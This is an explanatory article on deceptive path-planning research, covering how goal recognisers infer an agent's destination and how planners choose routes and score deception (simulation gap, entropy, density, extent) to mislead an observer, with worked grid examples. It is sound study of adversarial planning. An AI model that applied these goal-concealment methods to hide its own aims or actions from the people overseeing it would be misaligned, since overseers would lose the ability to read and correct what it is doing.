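# Deception-maximising planning: how agents choose actions that hide their goal from an observer

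## The problem of reaching a goal while hiding it

Deceptive planning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how an agent (a robot, a vehicle, a program) can pursue a goal while an observer stays unsure or wrong about what that goal is. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer tracks the convoy and plans to send an assassin once the destination is clear. The observer will learn the destination when the convoy stops there, so the planning problem is to find a route that makes the observer as unlikely as possible to work it out earlier.

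Every problem of this kind has five parts. The convoy is the agent. The five destinations are the candidate goals. One is the real goal, which the agent will reach, and the other four are decoy goals (some papers write "bogus goals"). The observer knows the candidates and performs goal recognition, which means inferring from the agent's behaviour which one it is pursuing. A score measures how inaccurate that inference is, either at a given moment or over a whole route. The planner is the algorithm that searches for behaviour with a good score. Masters and Sardina formulate this as an ordinary route-finding problem (a map, a start and a real goal) plus a set of candidate goals and a function that represents the observer. The function takes observations of the agent and returns a probability for each candidate.

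The observer in these problems is usually passive. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) explicitly assume that the adversary watches, revises its beliefs by a predetermined rule and may change what the agent gains on arrival, but makes no moves of its own. This is less general than a two-player game, in which both sides choose, but it allows an agent that knows the rule to calculate its best course of action. Masters and Sardina also assume that the observer is naive, meaning that it does not expect deception.

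### Paths, plans and policies

The simplest version takes place on a map represented as a graph, which is a set of locations (nodes) joined by connections (edges). Each edge has a cost, such as its length. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next, and its cost is the sum of its edge costs. For example, a convoy that drives along roads of length 3, 2 and 4 has followed a path of cost 9. An optimal path has the lowest possible cost from the start to the goal, and standard search algorithms such as A* find one quickly. The agent cares about cost because detours take time and fuel. The observer can also use cost to judge which goal is likely, by asking which candidate would make the convoy's movements so far look efficient.

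Many goals are not places, and for these researchers use a more general description called classical planning. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can perform it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends with the goal's facts true, where each action's preconditions hold when the agent performs it. For example, loading a red crate onto a ship has the precondition that the crate is on the dock, and its effects are that the crate is on the ship and no longer on the dock. Driving from one junction to the next can be described in the same way, with the vehicle's position as the fact that changes, so a path on a map is a special case of a plan.

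*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a port that has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and also take delivery of new cargo. The observer knows what was in the port at the start, but her sensors report only that something was loaded or that more cargo arrived, not which crate was involved. If the port loads the sensitive crate first, she can work out which crate has gone from what she knows about the remaining stock. If the new cargo arrives first, she cannot. The two plans contain the same actions and leave the dock in the same condition, but the order of the actions determines whether she learns which crate was loaded.

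Paths and classical plans assume that every action has a certain outcome. Where chance plays a part, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions,
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to each possible next state,
- a reward function, which attaches a number (positive or negative) to each transition.

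"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and the action. A fixed list of actions works poorly when outcomes are uncertain, because the third action may make no sense if the second went wrong. The solution to an MDP is therefore a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Researchers often multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

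A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In the experiments in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an agent on a grid earns 10,000 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each horizontal or vertical move. If the agent is three moves due south of the destination with nothing in the way, and we ignore discounting, moving north has a Q-value of 10,000 − 3 = 9,997. Moving south leaves the agent four moves away, so it needs five moves in total and the Q-value is 10,000 − 5 = 9,995. An honest agent picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. A deceptive agent can also use the Q-values for the decoy goals, which measure how sensible an action would look if the agent were really heading for one of them.

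### What the observer knows, in numbers

An observer's opinion about the agent's goal is a probability distribution, which gives each candidate goal a non-negative number so that the numbers total 1. If the observer starts with no reason to favour any of the convoy's five destinations, each gets 0.2. After watching for a while, she may give 0.6 to one and 0.1 to each of the other four. The probability of goal g given the observations O is usually written P(g | O). Papers on deceptive planning often call this distribution the observer's "belief", but the term doesn't imply that the observer has a mind, since the observer may be a program. Liu and colleagues remark that computer science had to widen the everyday definition of deception, which involves false belief, partly to include machines that have no beliefs.

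Shannon entropy puts a figure on how undecided such a distribution is. The formula is

H = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g),

where the sum runs over the candidate goals and a goal with probability zero adds nothing. The unit is the bit. With two goals at 0.5 each, log₂ 0.5 is −1, each goal contributes half a bit, and the entropy is 1 bit. That is the most that two goals allow, and it matches the intuition that one yes-or-no answer would settle the question. At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is about 0.47 bits. At 1 and 0 the observer is certain and the entropy is zero. The convoy's observer starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and is down to about 1.77 once one destination has reached 0.6.

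Entropy measures how uncertain the observer is about the agent's goal, but not whether her belief is correct. If she assigns probability 0.9 to the real goal and 0.1 to a decoy, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. It is the same if those probabilities are swapped, although the agent would much prefer that she favour the decoy. Entropy is therefore enough for an agent that only wants the observer undecided, but an agent that wants her confidently wrong needs a score that depends on which goal is real.

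### Showing the false and hiding the real

The military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley drew that distinction long before anyone programmed it, in a general theory of deception on which much of the planning literature relies. According to Liu and colleagues, Bell and Whaley define deception without moral judgement as "the distortion of perceived reality" and hold that there are only two ways to achieve it: simulation, which shows the false, and dissimulation, which hides the real. Each has three variants, and a deceiver typically combines several of the six to pursue a strategic objective.

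Masters and Sardina applied the distinction between simulation and dissimulation to route-finding, where, as they put it, the only reality is movement towards a goal. Simulation means making a decoy goal look more likely than the real one, for instance by driving straight at the decoy before turning off. Dissimulation means keeping the real goal from standing out, for instance by choosing roads that would suit several destinations about equally well. In the convoy example, successful simulation sends the assassin to the wrong place. If dissimulation works, his controller does not know where to send him, but she may still guess, and with five equally likely destinations she would be right one time in five.

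Masters and Sardina count a step as dissimulation when a decoy is at least as likely as the real goal, and as simulation only when a decoy is strictly likelier. Every case of simulation is therefore also a case of dissimulation. For example, a convoy that appears to be heading for the wrong town also hides its real destination.

### Deception-maximising planning

An ordinary planner looks for the most efficient plan that reaches the goal. A deception-maximising planner looks for the action or plan that most impairs the observer's goal recognition, according to a measure its designers fixed in advance. This description comes from Benke, Papasimeon and Miller's position paper on simulated military operations, *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (2021). They write that in the problems these methods address, deception is itself the goal, and success means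 that the observer's goal recognition has become less accurate.

Let D(π) be the deception score of a plan π under a given model of the observer. Among the plans that end at the real goal, the planner picks one with the highest D(π). It may score a whole plan at once, or score one action at a time and choose again at every step. A designer can still account for plan cost by capping it, using it to choose between equally deceptive plans, or including it in the quantity that the planner maximises.

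Benke and colleagues contrast these methods with military deceptions that unfold over time and serve a larger aim, a contrast that underlies the claim that such planners produce single acts of deception and no campaigns. They group five works under the description:

- In 2005 Root, De Mot and Feron, in *Randomized Path Planning with Deceptive Strategies*, planned flights for drones that scout a convoy's road before it sets out. The drones also fly along decoy streets, and the planner generates many sets of flights at random and keeps the one in which the place and time of the sightings are least correlated. The secret here is the convoy's route and not its destination.
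- In 2017 Masters and Sardina set out the convoy problem and searched for paths on which the real goal does not become the likeliest candidate until the agent is as close to it as the map allows.
- In 2018 Ornik and Topcu made the agent's reward depend on what the observer believes. In their running example, robbers profit from reaching a bank if the police expect them at another one, and pay a penalty if the police have guessed correctly.
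- In 2019 Kulkarni and colleagues dealt with observers who, like the one at the port, get only partial information. Their planner looks for a k-ambiguous plan, one whose observations remain consistent with at least k candidate goals.
- In 2021 Liu and colleagues treated each candidate goal as a separate reward function and chose actions from Q-values learned beforehand. One of their two methods keeps the entropy over the candidates high, and the other mixes in behaviour that looks irrational for all of them.

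## How the observer infers the goal

A planner can choose the most deceptive route only if it can predict what the observer will conclude from each one. Researchers took their models of the observer from goal recognition, a field that mostly studies agents that don't hide their goals. Older recognisers searched a plan library, a list of known ways to pursue each goal, for the entry that best matched the observed actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner. An observer who knows the map and the candidate goals can compute what an efficient agent would do to reach each goal and compare that with what she sees.

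### Plans that fit the observations and plans that avoid them

The 2009 method either keeps or rejects each candidate goal. It keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in order, possibly with unseen actions in between. In one example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Some optimal routes to I and K include both moves, but no optimal route to C does, so the observer rules out C. But a single wasted step can eliminate every candidate, including the correct one.

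Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), therefore turned the test into a probability. For each candidate goal G, the observer

1. finds the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observed actions O,
2. finds the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without including them,
3. subtracts the cost of avoiding the observations from the cost of including them, which gives a number Δ,
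4. converts Δ into the probability that an agent pursuing G would behave as observed, P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)),
5. multiplies this by the prior probability of G, and rescales the results so that they total 1 across the candidates.

If the observed actions are a very inefficient way to reach G, Δ is large and P(O | G) is close to zero. If they don't change the cost of reaching G, Δ is zero and P(O | G) is one half. The constant β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to be efficient. When β is high, even a small detour greatly lowers P(O | G).

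Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid on which diagonal moves cost √2. After six moves, the cheapest plan for goal A costs about 11.2 if it includes the observed moves and about 8.1 if it doesn't, so Δ is about 3.2. For goal C, Δ is only about 0.8, so C is more likely than A. No optimal plan for any goal fits the whole walk, so the 2009 method would have rejected all the candidates.

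The method works with any classical planner. The observer adds an extra fact to the planning problem that becomes true only once the observed actions have all occurred in order. For each candidate goal G, she then uses the planner to find an optimal plan that reaches G with this fact true, and another that reaches G with it false. She must solve both planning problems again for every candidate after each new observation.

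The formula is also an approximation, because for each goal it compares only the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that does not, and ignores how many plans there are of each kind. Suppose G has four lowest-cost plans and only one contains the observed actions. An agent choosing among the four at random would take those actions one time in four, but Δ is zero, so the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and defend the approximation for cases where low-cost plans are much likelier than high-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost.

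### A formula that needs only the present position

On a map, the calculation can be much shorter. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), simplified it in two steps.

They began by replacing the cost of the cheapest route that avoids the observations with the cost of the cheapest route overall from the start. The two costs are usually equal, and differ only when every optimal route to the goal runs through the observations. If the agent has already strayed from every optimal route, those routes avoid the observations by definition. If the agent is on one optimal route but another bypasses the observed points, the route that avoids them has the same cost.

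Next they split the cost of a route through the observations into the part that the agent has already travelled and the cheapest way onward from its present position. The part already travelled is the same whichever goal we consider, so it cannot change which goal ranks higher, and they dropped it. What remains is the cost difference. With s for the start, n for the present position and g for a candidate goal,

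cost difference = (cheapest cost from n to g) − (cheapest cost from s to g).

The lower this number is, the more likely g is to be the goal. It is negative when the agent is closer to g than it was at the start, and positive when the agent is further away.

The formula does not depend on the route between s and n, so an observer who knows the start and the candidate goals can calculate the probability of every goal at every location before the agent appears. Masters and Sardina call the stored results a "heat map". They suggest that airport security staff could use one to watch only the places where a particular boarding gate is the most likely destination, instead of tracking people through the whole terminal. A heat map is equally useful to a deceptive planner, which can look up the probabilities the observer would assign at any location while it searches for a route.

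Ramírez and Geffner had considered and rejected the first of these two steps. On a grid without diagonal moves, only one optimal route leads to a goal straight ahead of the agent. An agent bound for that goal would have to make the moves that the observer saw, whereas an agent bound for a goal off to one side could have made others. They argued that the observations should therefore favour the goal straight ahead, as they do under the original formula. Masters and Sardina reply that this advantage disappears as soon as a second optimal route exists. They construct a grid with two optimal routes to one goal and 3,003 to another, and the original formula rates the goals as equally likely even though the first leaves the agent far less choice.

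That case never arose in the problems that Masters and Sardina generated at random from video-game maps and room layouts. The first simplification gave the same probabilities as the original formula, and in some tests it took a twelfth of the time. The single-observation formula always gave the same most likely goal as the original, but its exact probabilities often differed.

### The grid example

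In this example, an agent on a grid moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per move. It starts at (0,0). Its real goal R is at (6,4) and the only decoy, D, is at (10,0). Both are 10 moves from the start. The observer initially treats both goals as equally likely, and the probability it assigns to each is proportional to e^(−cost difference).

| Position | Moves to R | Moves to D | Cost difference for R | Cost difference for D | Probability of R |
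|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0,1) | 9 | 11 | −1 | +1 | 0.88 |
| (6,0) | 4 | 4 | −6 | −6 | 0.50 |
| (7,0) | 5 | 3 | −5 | −7 | 0.12 |
| (10,0) | 8 | 0 | −2 | −10 | under 0.001 |

For (0,1), the calculation is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 2.718 / 3.086, or about 0.88. One move north is strong evidence for R because it takes the agent closer to R and further from D.

In the full heat map, the two goals are equally likely at every point along the bottom row from the start to (6,0), and along the diagonal from there to (10,4). R is more likely above that line and D is more likely below it.

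The table uses a plain exponential because of the problem with exact probabilities. With single-observation cost differences and β = 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives R a probability of 0.73 at (0,1), 0.50 at (6,0) and 0.47 at (10,0). The last figure is far too high, since the agent is then standing on D. The formula flattens out for large negative inputs, and single-observation cost differences are nearly always negative. Masters and Sardina therefore add a large constant to all the cost differences, which leaves their order unchanged. As the constant grows, the results approach those of the plain exponential.

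The probabilities also depend on β, which the table sets to 1. At (0,1), the observer would give R a probability of 0.73 with β = 0.5 and 0.98 with β = 2. The order of the goals stays the same, so a result about which goal the observer ranks first is more robust than one about how confident she is.

The exceptional case occurs at (6,0). D lies straight ahead of an agent that has moved along the bottom row, and any route to D that avoids the observed squares costs 12 instead of 10. Ramírez and Geffner's Δ is therefore −2 for D and 0 for R, and with β = 1 their observer assigns D a probability of about 0.64. A planner that used the single-observation formula would calculate equal probabilities for D and R. The observer's higher probability for D would help this agent, but it would work against the agent if D were the real goal.

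### Uncertain outcomes, partial views and trained recognisers

In a Markov decision process, an action can have several outcomes, so the cost of a single best route is no longer defined. Liu and colleagues use Q-values instead. For each candidate goal, their observer takes the Q-value of each action the agent chose and subtracts the Q-value of the best action available at that point. The difference is zero if the choice was optimal for that goal and negative otherwise. The observer adds up these differences over all the actions so far and makes the probability of each goal proportional to its prior probability multiplied by e raised to the total.

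On the example grid this gives the probabilities in the table, provided that later rewards count in full. A move away from a goal has a Q-value 2 lower than a move towards it, so an agent that walks along the bottom row to (10,0) has a total of 0 for D and −8 for R. In general the total equals minus the cost of the route so far, minus the single-observation cost difference. The cost so far again cancels out, so the observer's opinion does not depend on the route, even though she adds up every step of it. This no longer holds when actions have random outcomes, because the observer then judges only the agent's decisions. A drone's decision to fly north is evidence of a northern destination, but a gust of wind that blows it north is not. To tell the two apart, she needs to see the agent's actions as well as its positions.

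Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, also model the agent as a decision process, but their observer expects some randomness. For each goal, she imagines a policy that keeps costs low while remaining as unpredictable as possible, with a parameter α setting the balance. She expects perfect efficiency as α approaches zero and random wandering as it grows without limit, at which point the agent's actions reveal nothing about its goal. Savas and colleagues derive an approximate formula that, like the single-observation formula, needs only the start and the present state, so the observer can compute her predictions in advance.

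Unlike the cost-based formulas, this model takes the number of routes into account. On the example grid, only one of the 210 optimal routes from (0,0) to R goes through (6,0). The only optimal route to D also goes through (6,0). An observer who uses this model and expects a highly efficient agent would therefore strongly favour D at (6,0), where the single-observation formula gives a tie.

The observer in Kulkarni and colleagues' port example has a different problem because her sensors do not reveal which crate moved. She can keep track of every state consistent with the sensor reports and rule out a goal only when none of those states is compatible with it. This gives her a list of possible goals but not their probabilities.

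All of these observers start from an explicit theory of how agents behave, whereas a neural recogniser learns from examples. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. The network takes the agent's coordinates at each step and outputs a probability for each of five candidate goals. They trained it on routes from an honest shortest-path planner, cut off at random points so that it learned to guess the goal from incomplete journeys. Such a recogniser can respond to the shape of a route as well as to its latest point. But it learns what counts as normal travel from its training data, so training it on shortest paths builds in the shortest-path assumption without an explicit formula.

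### How often recognisers are right

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem, with 15 problems for each setting. In one kind, the agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw a tenth of the actions, the correct word was always among the top-ranked candidates, but on average six words shared the top rank. With half the actions visible, about two words shared it, and with all of them visible, there was nearly always a single top-ranked word. These results came from a planner that finds optimal plans, which took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute per problem, but the correct word was among the top-ranked only 54% of the time with half the actions visible and 73% with all of them.

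The agents in these tests were honest, though not always efficient. An observer often cannot identify even an honest agent's goal until late in its journey. In their work on deceptive paths, Masters and Sardina ran the recogniser on optimal routes through 50 game-map problems with four candidate goals each. They looked only at the part of each route before the agent came so close to its goal that no other candidate could rank as high. The recogniser had not ranked the real goal above all the others on 40% of the routes halfway along that part, and on 12% near its end. A deceptive planner should therefore get credit only for the confusion it adds to this baseline.

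Cao and colleagues measured what happens when the recogniser keeps learning. In each of 400 encounters, their network predicted the goal from the first 40 to 60% of the agent's route, and they then updated it on the full route and the true goal. When the agent used the entropy-based method of Liu and colleagues, the network initially gave the true goal a fairly low probability, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its training on optimal routes. That probability then rose steadily, because the agent kept to much the same path and the network learned to associate that path with the goal.

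### What a deceiver can exploit

The cost-based observer is easy to mislead because she assumes that the agent is close to optimal. On the example grid, continuing from (6,0) to (7,0) before turning towards R adds only two moves, but it lowers the probability of R from 0.50 to 0.12. She treats the move to (7,0) as evidence for D because an efficient agent bound for R would not have made it. Savas and colleagues found that when the observer expects little efficiency, the best deceptive policy is to take the shortest route to the real goal, since no detour would change her mind.

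The observer is also naive, which Masters and Sardina consider reasonable for a first or only encounter. They accept that an observer who met the same agent repeatedly would probably adapt. Their later paper, *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019), proposes a recogniser that adjusts its confidence when the agent's behaviour looks suboptimal, which is a step towards a suspicious observer.

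The single-observation formula doesn't account for the agent's route, which leads to mistakes that few people would make. Suppose the agent walks to D at (10,0) and continues north without stopping. A human observer would conclude that D was not the destination. The formula still gives D a probability of more than 0.99 at (10,1), and even at (10,4), four moves beyond D, it gives the two goals equal probability. Masters and Sardina point out this difference between human and automated observers. A planner that relies on this difference may score very well when measured by the formula but fail to deceive a human guard.

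Finally, the observer and the agent must consider the same candidate goals. The observer never considers that the agent might be going anywhere else, so any probability the real goal loses goes to the decoys. The agent also has to know how likely she thought each goal was at the outset. If she began with 0.9 on R, she still gives it 0.9 at (6,0), where the agent expected a tie. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy computed against a particular model of the observer is optimal only if the real observer reasons the same way, which they think is unlikely.

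## How the deceptiveness of a step or a plan is scored

An observer model gives a probability for every candidate goal at every point of a route. To compare whole routes, a planner has to turn those probabilities into a score, and different scores rank the routes differently. Three routes across the example grid illustrate this. The agent starts at (0,0), its real goal R is at (6,4) and the decoy D is at (10,0).

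- Path A runs along the bottom row to (6,0) and then straight up to R. It costs 10, the lowest possible.
- Path B continues along the bottom row to D, goes up to (10,4) and then left to R. It costs 18.
- Path C goes up to (0,4) and then right to R. It also costs 10.

The observer is the same as before, so she starts with both goals equally likely.

Masters and Sardina measure deception in three ways. Magnitude is how uncertain or wrong the observer is at a single step, density depends on how many steps are truthful, and extent is how far the agent gets before the deception ends.

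### Magnitude at a single step

A step is truthful if the observer then rates the real goal strictly likelier than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. That classification is all or nothing. To express degrees, Masters and Sardina use one formula for simulation and another for dissimulation. The first is the gap between the likeliest decoy and the real goal:

simulation = (highest probability of any decoy) − (probability of the real goal).

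The gap lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the observer favours a decoy. At (7,0) she assigns probability 0.88 to D and 0.12 to R, so the gap is 0.76. At (0,1) the probabilities are reversed and the gap is −0.76.

The formula includes only the most likely decoy. Suppose there are five goals. If the observer assigns a probability of 0.04 to the real goal and 0.24 to each decoy, the gap between the most likely decoy and the real goal is 0.20. If she assigns 0.40 to the real goal, 0.60 to one decoy and zero to the rest, the gap is still 0.20, even though she considers the real goal ten times as likely.

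*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) gives the agent a cost to minimise, equal to 1 minus the simulation gap. That is 1 plus the probability of the real goal, minus the highest probability of any decoy. The cost runs from 0, when the observer is certain of a decoy, to 2, when she is certain of the real goal. The paper calls the resulting behaviour exaggeration and contrasts it with ambiguity, in which the agent avoids favouring any goal for as long as possible before it turns towards the real one. On the example grid, an agent that only minimised the cost could walk to D and stay there, so the planner must also require it to reach R eventually.

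Masters and Sardina use Shannon entropy, −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), to score dissimulation, but their printed formula lacks the minus sign. Without it, the result is never positive and is highest when the observer is certain, which is the opposite of what they describe. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) repeats the omission. Both papers call the quantity Shannon's entropy and describe it as a measure of ambiguity, so the missing sign is almost certainly a misprint.

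High entropy does not guarantee a deceptive step. If the observer assigns three goals probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the real goal is the one at 0.4, the step is truthful, yet the entropy is 1.57 bits out of a possible 1.58. Entropy can also be very low when the observer is being deceived. It is about 0.004 bits when the agent is on D, so a planner that maximises entropy would avoid that square, even though maximising the simulation gap would lead the agent there.

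### Density and extent

Density is one divided by the number of truthful steps on the path:

density = 1 / (number of truthful steps).

Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps in a path, so it isn't a proportion, despite its name. Deceptive steps don't affect it. Paths A and B each have four truthful steps, so both have a density of 0.25, although path A is 10 moves long and path B is 18. Masters and Sardina chose this formula because they wanted to give the observer as few chances as possible to identify the real goal.

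Extent concerns the last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful. An agent wants this point to come as late as possible, but the number of steps before it is a poor measure of lateness. Masters and Sardina show this with two paths. One has its last deceptive point at step 312, with 200 steps left, and the other at step 203, with only 10 left. The agent deceives for more steps on the first path, but then has to travel 200 steps with its goal exposed.

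Counting steps also rewards an agent for wasting time. Suppose the agent on the example grid paces between (0,0) and (1,0) for 200 moves and then follows path A. The observer rates the goals equally likely on both squares, so the last deceptive point moves from step 6 to step 206, even though the agent is no closer to R at that point. Keren, Gal and Karpas counted steps in their work on redesigning environments so that an agent's goal shows sooner. Once they allowed inefficient paths, they had to impose a budget, because such paths can be infinitely long.

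Masters and Sardina instead measure how much of the necessary journey the agent has completed. With s for the start, n for the present position and g for the real goal,

path completion = (cheapest cost from s to g) − (cheapest cost from n to g).

Extent is path completion at the last deceptive point. Path completion is like task completion in a project plan, in that it depends on how much work remains and not on how much effort has gone into wrong turns. The start is 10 moves from R. On path A the last deceptive point is (6,0), which is 4 moves from R, so the extent is 10 − 4 = 6. On path B it is (10,4), also 4 moves from R, so the extent is again 6. On path C the first move is truthful, so the last deceptive point is the start and the extent is 0.

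No path on this grid can have an extent above 6. D is 8 moves from R, so any square fewer than 4 moves from R is more than 4 moves from D, and the observer favours R there.

Extent does not depend on anything before the last deceptive point. Consider an agent that steps up to (0,1), walks right along that row to (7,1), and then goes up to (7,4) and left to R. The observer favours R for seven squares in a row, from (0,1) to (6,1). At (7,1) the goals are tied, and after that she favours R again. The extent is 6, the same as for path A, but an assassin's controller could have acted on any of those seven early steps. Density differs between the two paths, because this one has 11 truthful steps and path A has 4.

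Masters and Sardina call a route like this one weakly deceptive. A strongly deceptive route has no truthful step before its last deceptive point. Paths A and B are strongly deceptive, but so is path C, because its only deceptive point is the start. The label therefore describes the order of truthful and deceptive steps, not the amount of deception.

### Why every fully observed path ends truthfully

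Every path has a last deceptive point if the observer starts with no preference among the goals and sees everything. All the goals are equally likely at the start, so the starting point is deceptive. The final step is truthful because the observer sees the agent arrive, which means that calculating density never requires a division by zero.

The cost-difference formula cannot always show that the agent has reached its goal. When the agent reaches R after starting 10 moves away, the cost difference for R is −10. No other goal can have a lower one, because the agent cannot have come more than 10 moves closer to anything, but another goal can match it. A decoy at (6,8), directly above R, would be 14 moves from the start and 4 from R, which also gives −10. The observer could not tell whether the agent had arrived at R or was passing through on its way to the decoy. Masters and Sardina deal with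 this in a footnote by assuming one further observation, in which the agent stays where it is.

Whether the start of a path is deceptive depends on the observer's prior beliefs. If she initially assigns R a probability of 0.9, all of path A is truthful. Under partial observation, a path can also lack a truthful ending, because an observer who never sees the final state clearly may never learn the goal. This makes the k-ambiguous plans of Kulkarni and colleagues possible.

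### Paths A, B and C compared

The table gives the main scores for the three paths. The averages cover every step after the start, and Q, C and S are ratios defined below in the discussion of cost.

| Score | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path cost | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Truthful steps | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Density | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Extent | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average simulation gap | −0.37 | 0.15 | −0.97 |
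| Average entropy, in bits | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Probability of R halfway along | 0.50 | 0.002 | over 0.999 |
| Steps after the last deceptive point | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Deceptive quantity (Q) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Deception cost (C) | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Deception score (S) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Paths A and B tie on density and extent. Of the three paths, a planner that maximised average entropy would choose A, because the observer stays at a full bit of uncertainty for six of the ten moves. A planner that maximised the average simulation gap would choose B, because it convinces the observer for seven moves that the agent is bound for D. If we calculate dissimulation with the sign as Masters and Sardina printed it, path C scores highest, even though it gives the goal away on its first move.

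With this observer, B's advantage requires a detour. After t moves along a shortest route to R, the agent is t moves closer to R and at most t moves closer to any decoy, so no decoy can have a lower cost difference than R. The agent can still create ambiguity without extra moves if a decoy ties with R, as on path A, but simulation, which makes a decoy look likelier than R, always requires a detour.

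Xu and colleagues propose a weighted sum of the two magnitudes, with weights that total 1. With the averages in the table, B scores better than A once the weight on simulation exceeds about 0.24, so equal weights favour B. The two magnitudes also have different scales, since the simulation gap never exceeds 1 but the maximum entropy grows with the number of goals.

Magnitudes also depend on how the observer converts cost differences into probabilities. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) uses Ramírez and Geffner's conversion. With single-observation cost differences and β = 1, that conversion gives a simulation gap on D of 0.06, compared with 0.999 under the plain exponential used here. The truthful steps, density and extent don't change, because they depend only on how the observer ranks the goals.

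### Averages, totals and checkpoints

A magnitude describes a single step, so later researchers had to decide how to combine the scores for the steps of a path. Liu and colleagues average the simulation gap over the steps observed so far. An average of zero can mean that the observer was undecided throughout, or that she was convinced of a decoy for half the path and of the real goal for the other half.

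Xu and colleagues score a path by adding up its stretches of road, each of which contributes its length multiplied by (1 + magnitude). Their planner looks for the path with the highest total within a fixed distance limit. For simulation the magnitude is never below −1, so no stretch can lower the total, which favours paths that use up the distance limit. Xu and colleagues report that their paths start to contain loops when the limit is generous, and they present this as useful for an agent with time to spare. The score can therefore also favour a longer path that is no more deceptive per step. On the example grid, path B has a higher total entropy than path A (9.1 bits against 6.7) but a lower average.

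Averaging does not remove the incentive to waste time. The agent that paces for 200 moves before taking path A has an average entropy of 0.98 bits, up from 0.67, because it spends nearly the whole journey on tied squares. A distance limit or a separate penalty for path length is still necessary.

The simplest score is the probability that the observer gives to the real goal. Liu and colleagues record it at nine checkpoints, from 10% to 90% of the way along the path. Unlike a single average, this shows when the observer works out the goal. Halfway along, she gives R a probability of 0.50 on path A, 0.002 on path B and over 0.999 on path C. But because the checkpoints are fractions of each path's length, a long detour early on pushes the revealing part towards the end. Adding 200 moves of early pacing to path A, for example, makes the score 0.50 at all nine checkpoints. Liu and colleagues also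 report path cost, which would reveal the detour.

Cao and colleagues also use the probability of the true goal, path length as a multiple of the shortest possible, and the number of steps after the last deceptive point. Pacing at the beginning does not affect this count, so it avoids the problem that Masters and Sardina found with counting from the start. If every move has length 1 and the agent takes the shortest route from its last deceptive point to its goal, the count gives the same information as extent. On path A, for example, the 4 remaining steps are the 10 necessary moves minus the extent of 6. If the agent wanders after that point, the count goes up but the extent does not, so the count is the better measure for an agent that is in danger whenever its goal is known.

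Xu and colleagues object to planning around the last deceptive point because a single decoy determines its location. Masters and Sardina compare all the decoys to calculate the best location, but the result depends on the one that lets the agent come closest to the real goal before the deception ends. Adding up magnitudes instead uses the probabilities of all the goals at every node, at least when the magnitude is entropy. Xu and colleagues compare the resulting paths using the F-measure, a standard accuracy measure for recognisers that combines precision (how often the recogniser is right when it names a goal) with recall (how often it names a goal when that goal is the real one). A lower F-measure means more deceptive paths. Calculating it requires many test problems, so it can evaluate a planning method but not score a single path.

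### Deception for the money

Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, define deception without any observer. They call an action truthful if it is the first action of some optimal plan from the present state to the real goal, and deceptive otherwise. They check this afresh after every action, so an agent that makes one wrong move and then takes the best route from its new position has performed one deceptive action. From this they build three ratios:

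- deceptive quantity (Q) = deceptive actions / all actions in the plan,
- deception cost (C) = (cost of the plan − cost of an optimal plan) / cost of the plan,
- deception score (S) = Q / C, or 0 if the plan is optimal.

In one of their examples, an agent has to collect coloured keys and open padlocks on the way to its goal. The lowest plan cost is 24. A plan that achieves a similar decoy goal first has a cost of 48 and contains 14 deceptive actions, so Q is 0.29, C is 0.50 and S is 0.58. A plan that first collects the keys needed for both goals has a cost of 30 and contains 4 deceptive actions, so Q is 0.13, C is 0.20 and S is 0.67. The second plan has fewer deceptive actions but a higher S because it adds less cost per deceptive action.

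When every action costs 1, the number of actions equals the cost of the plan, so the two cancel out. The deception score is then the number of deceptive actions divided by the extra cost, which gives 14/24 for one plan and 4/6 for the other.

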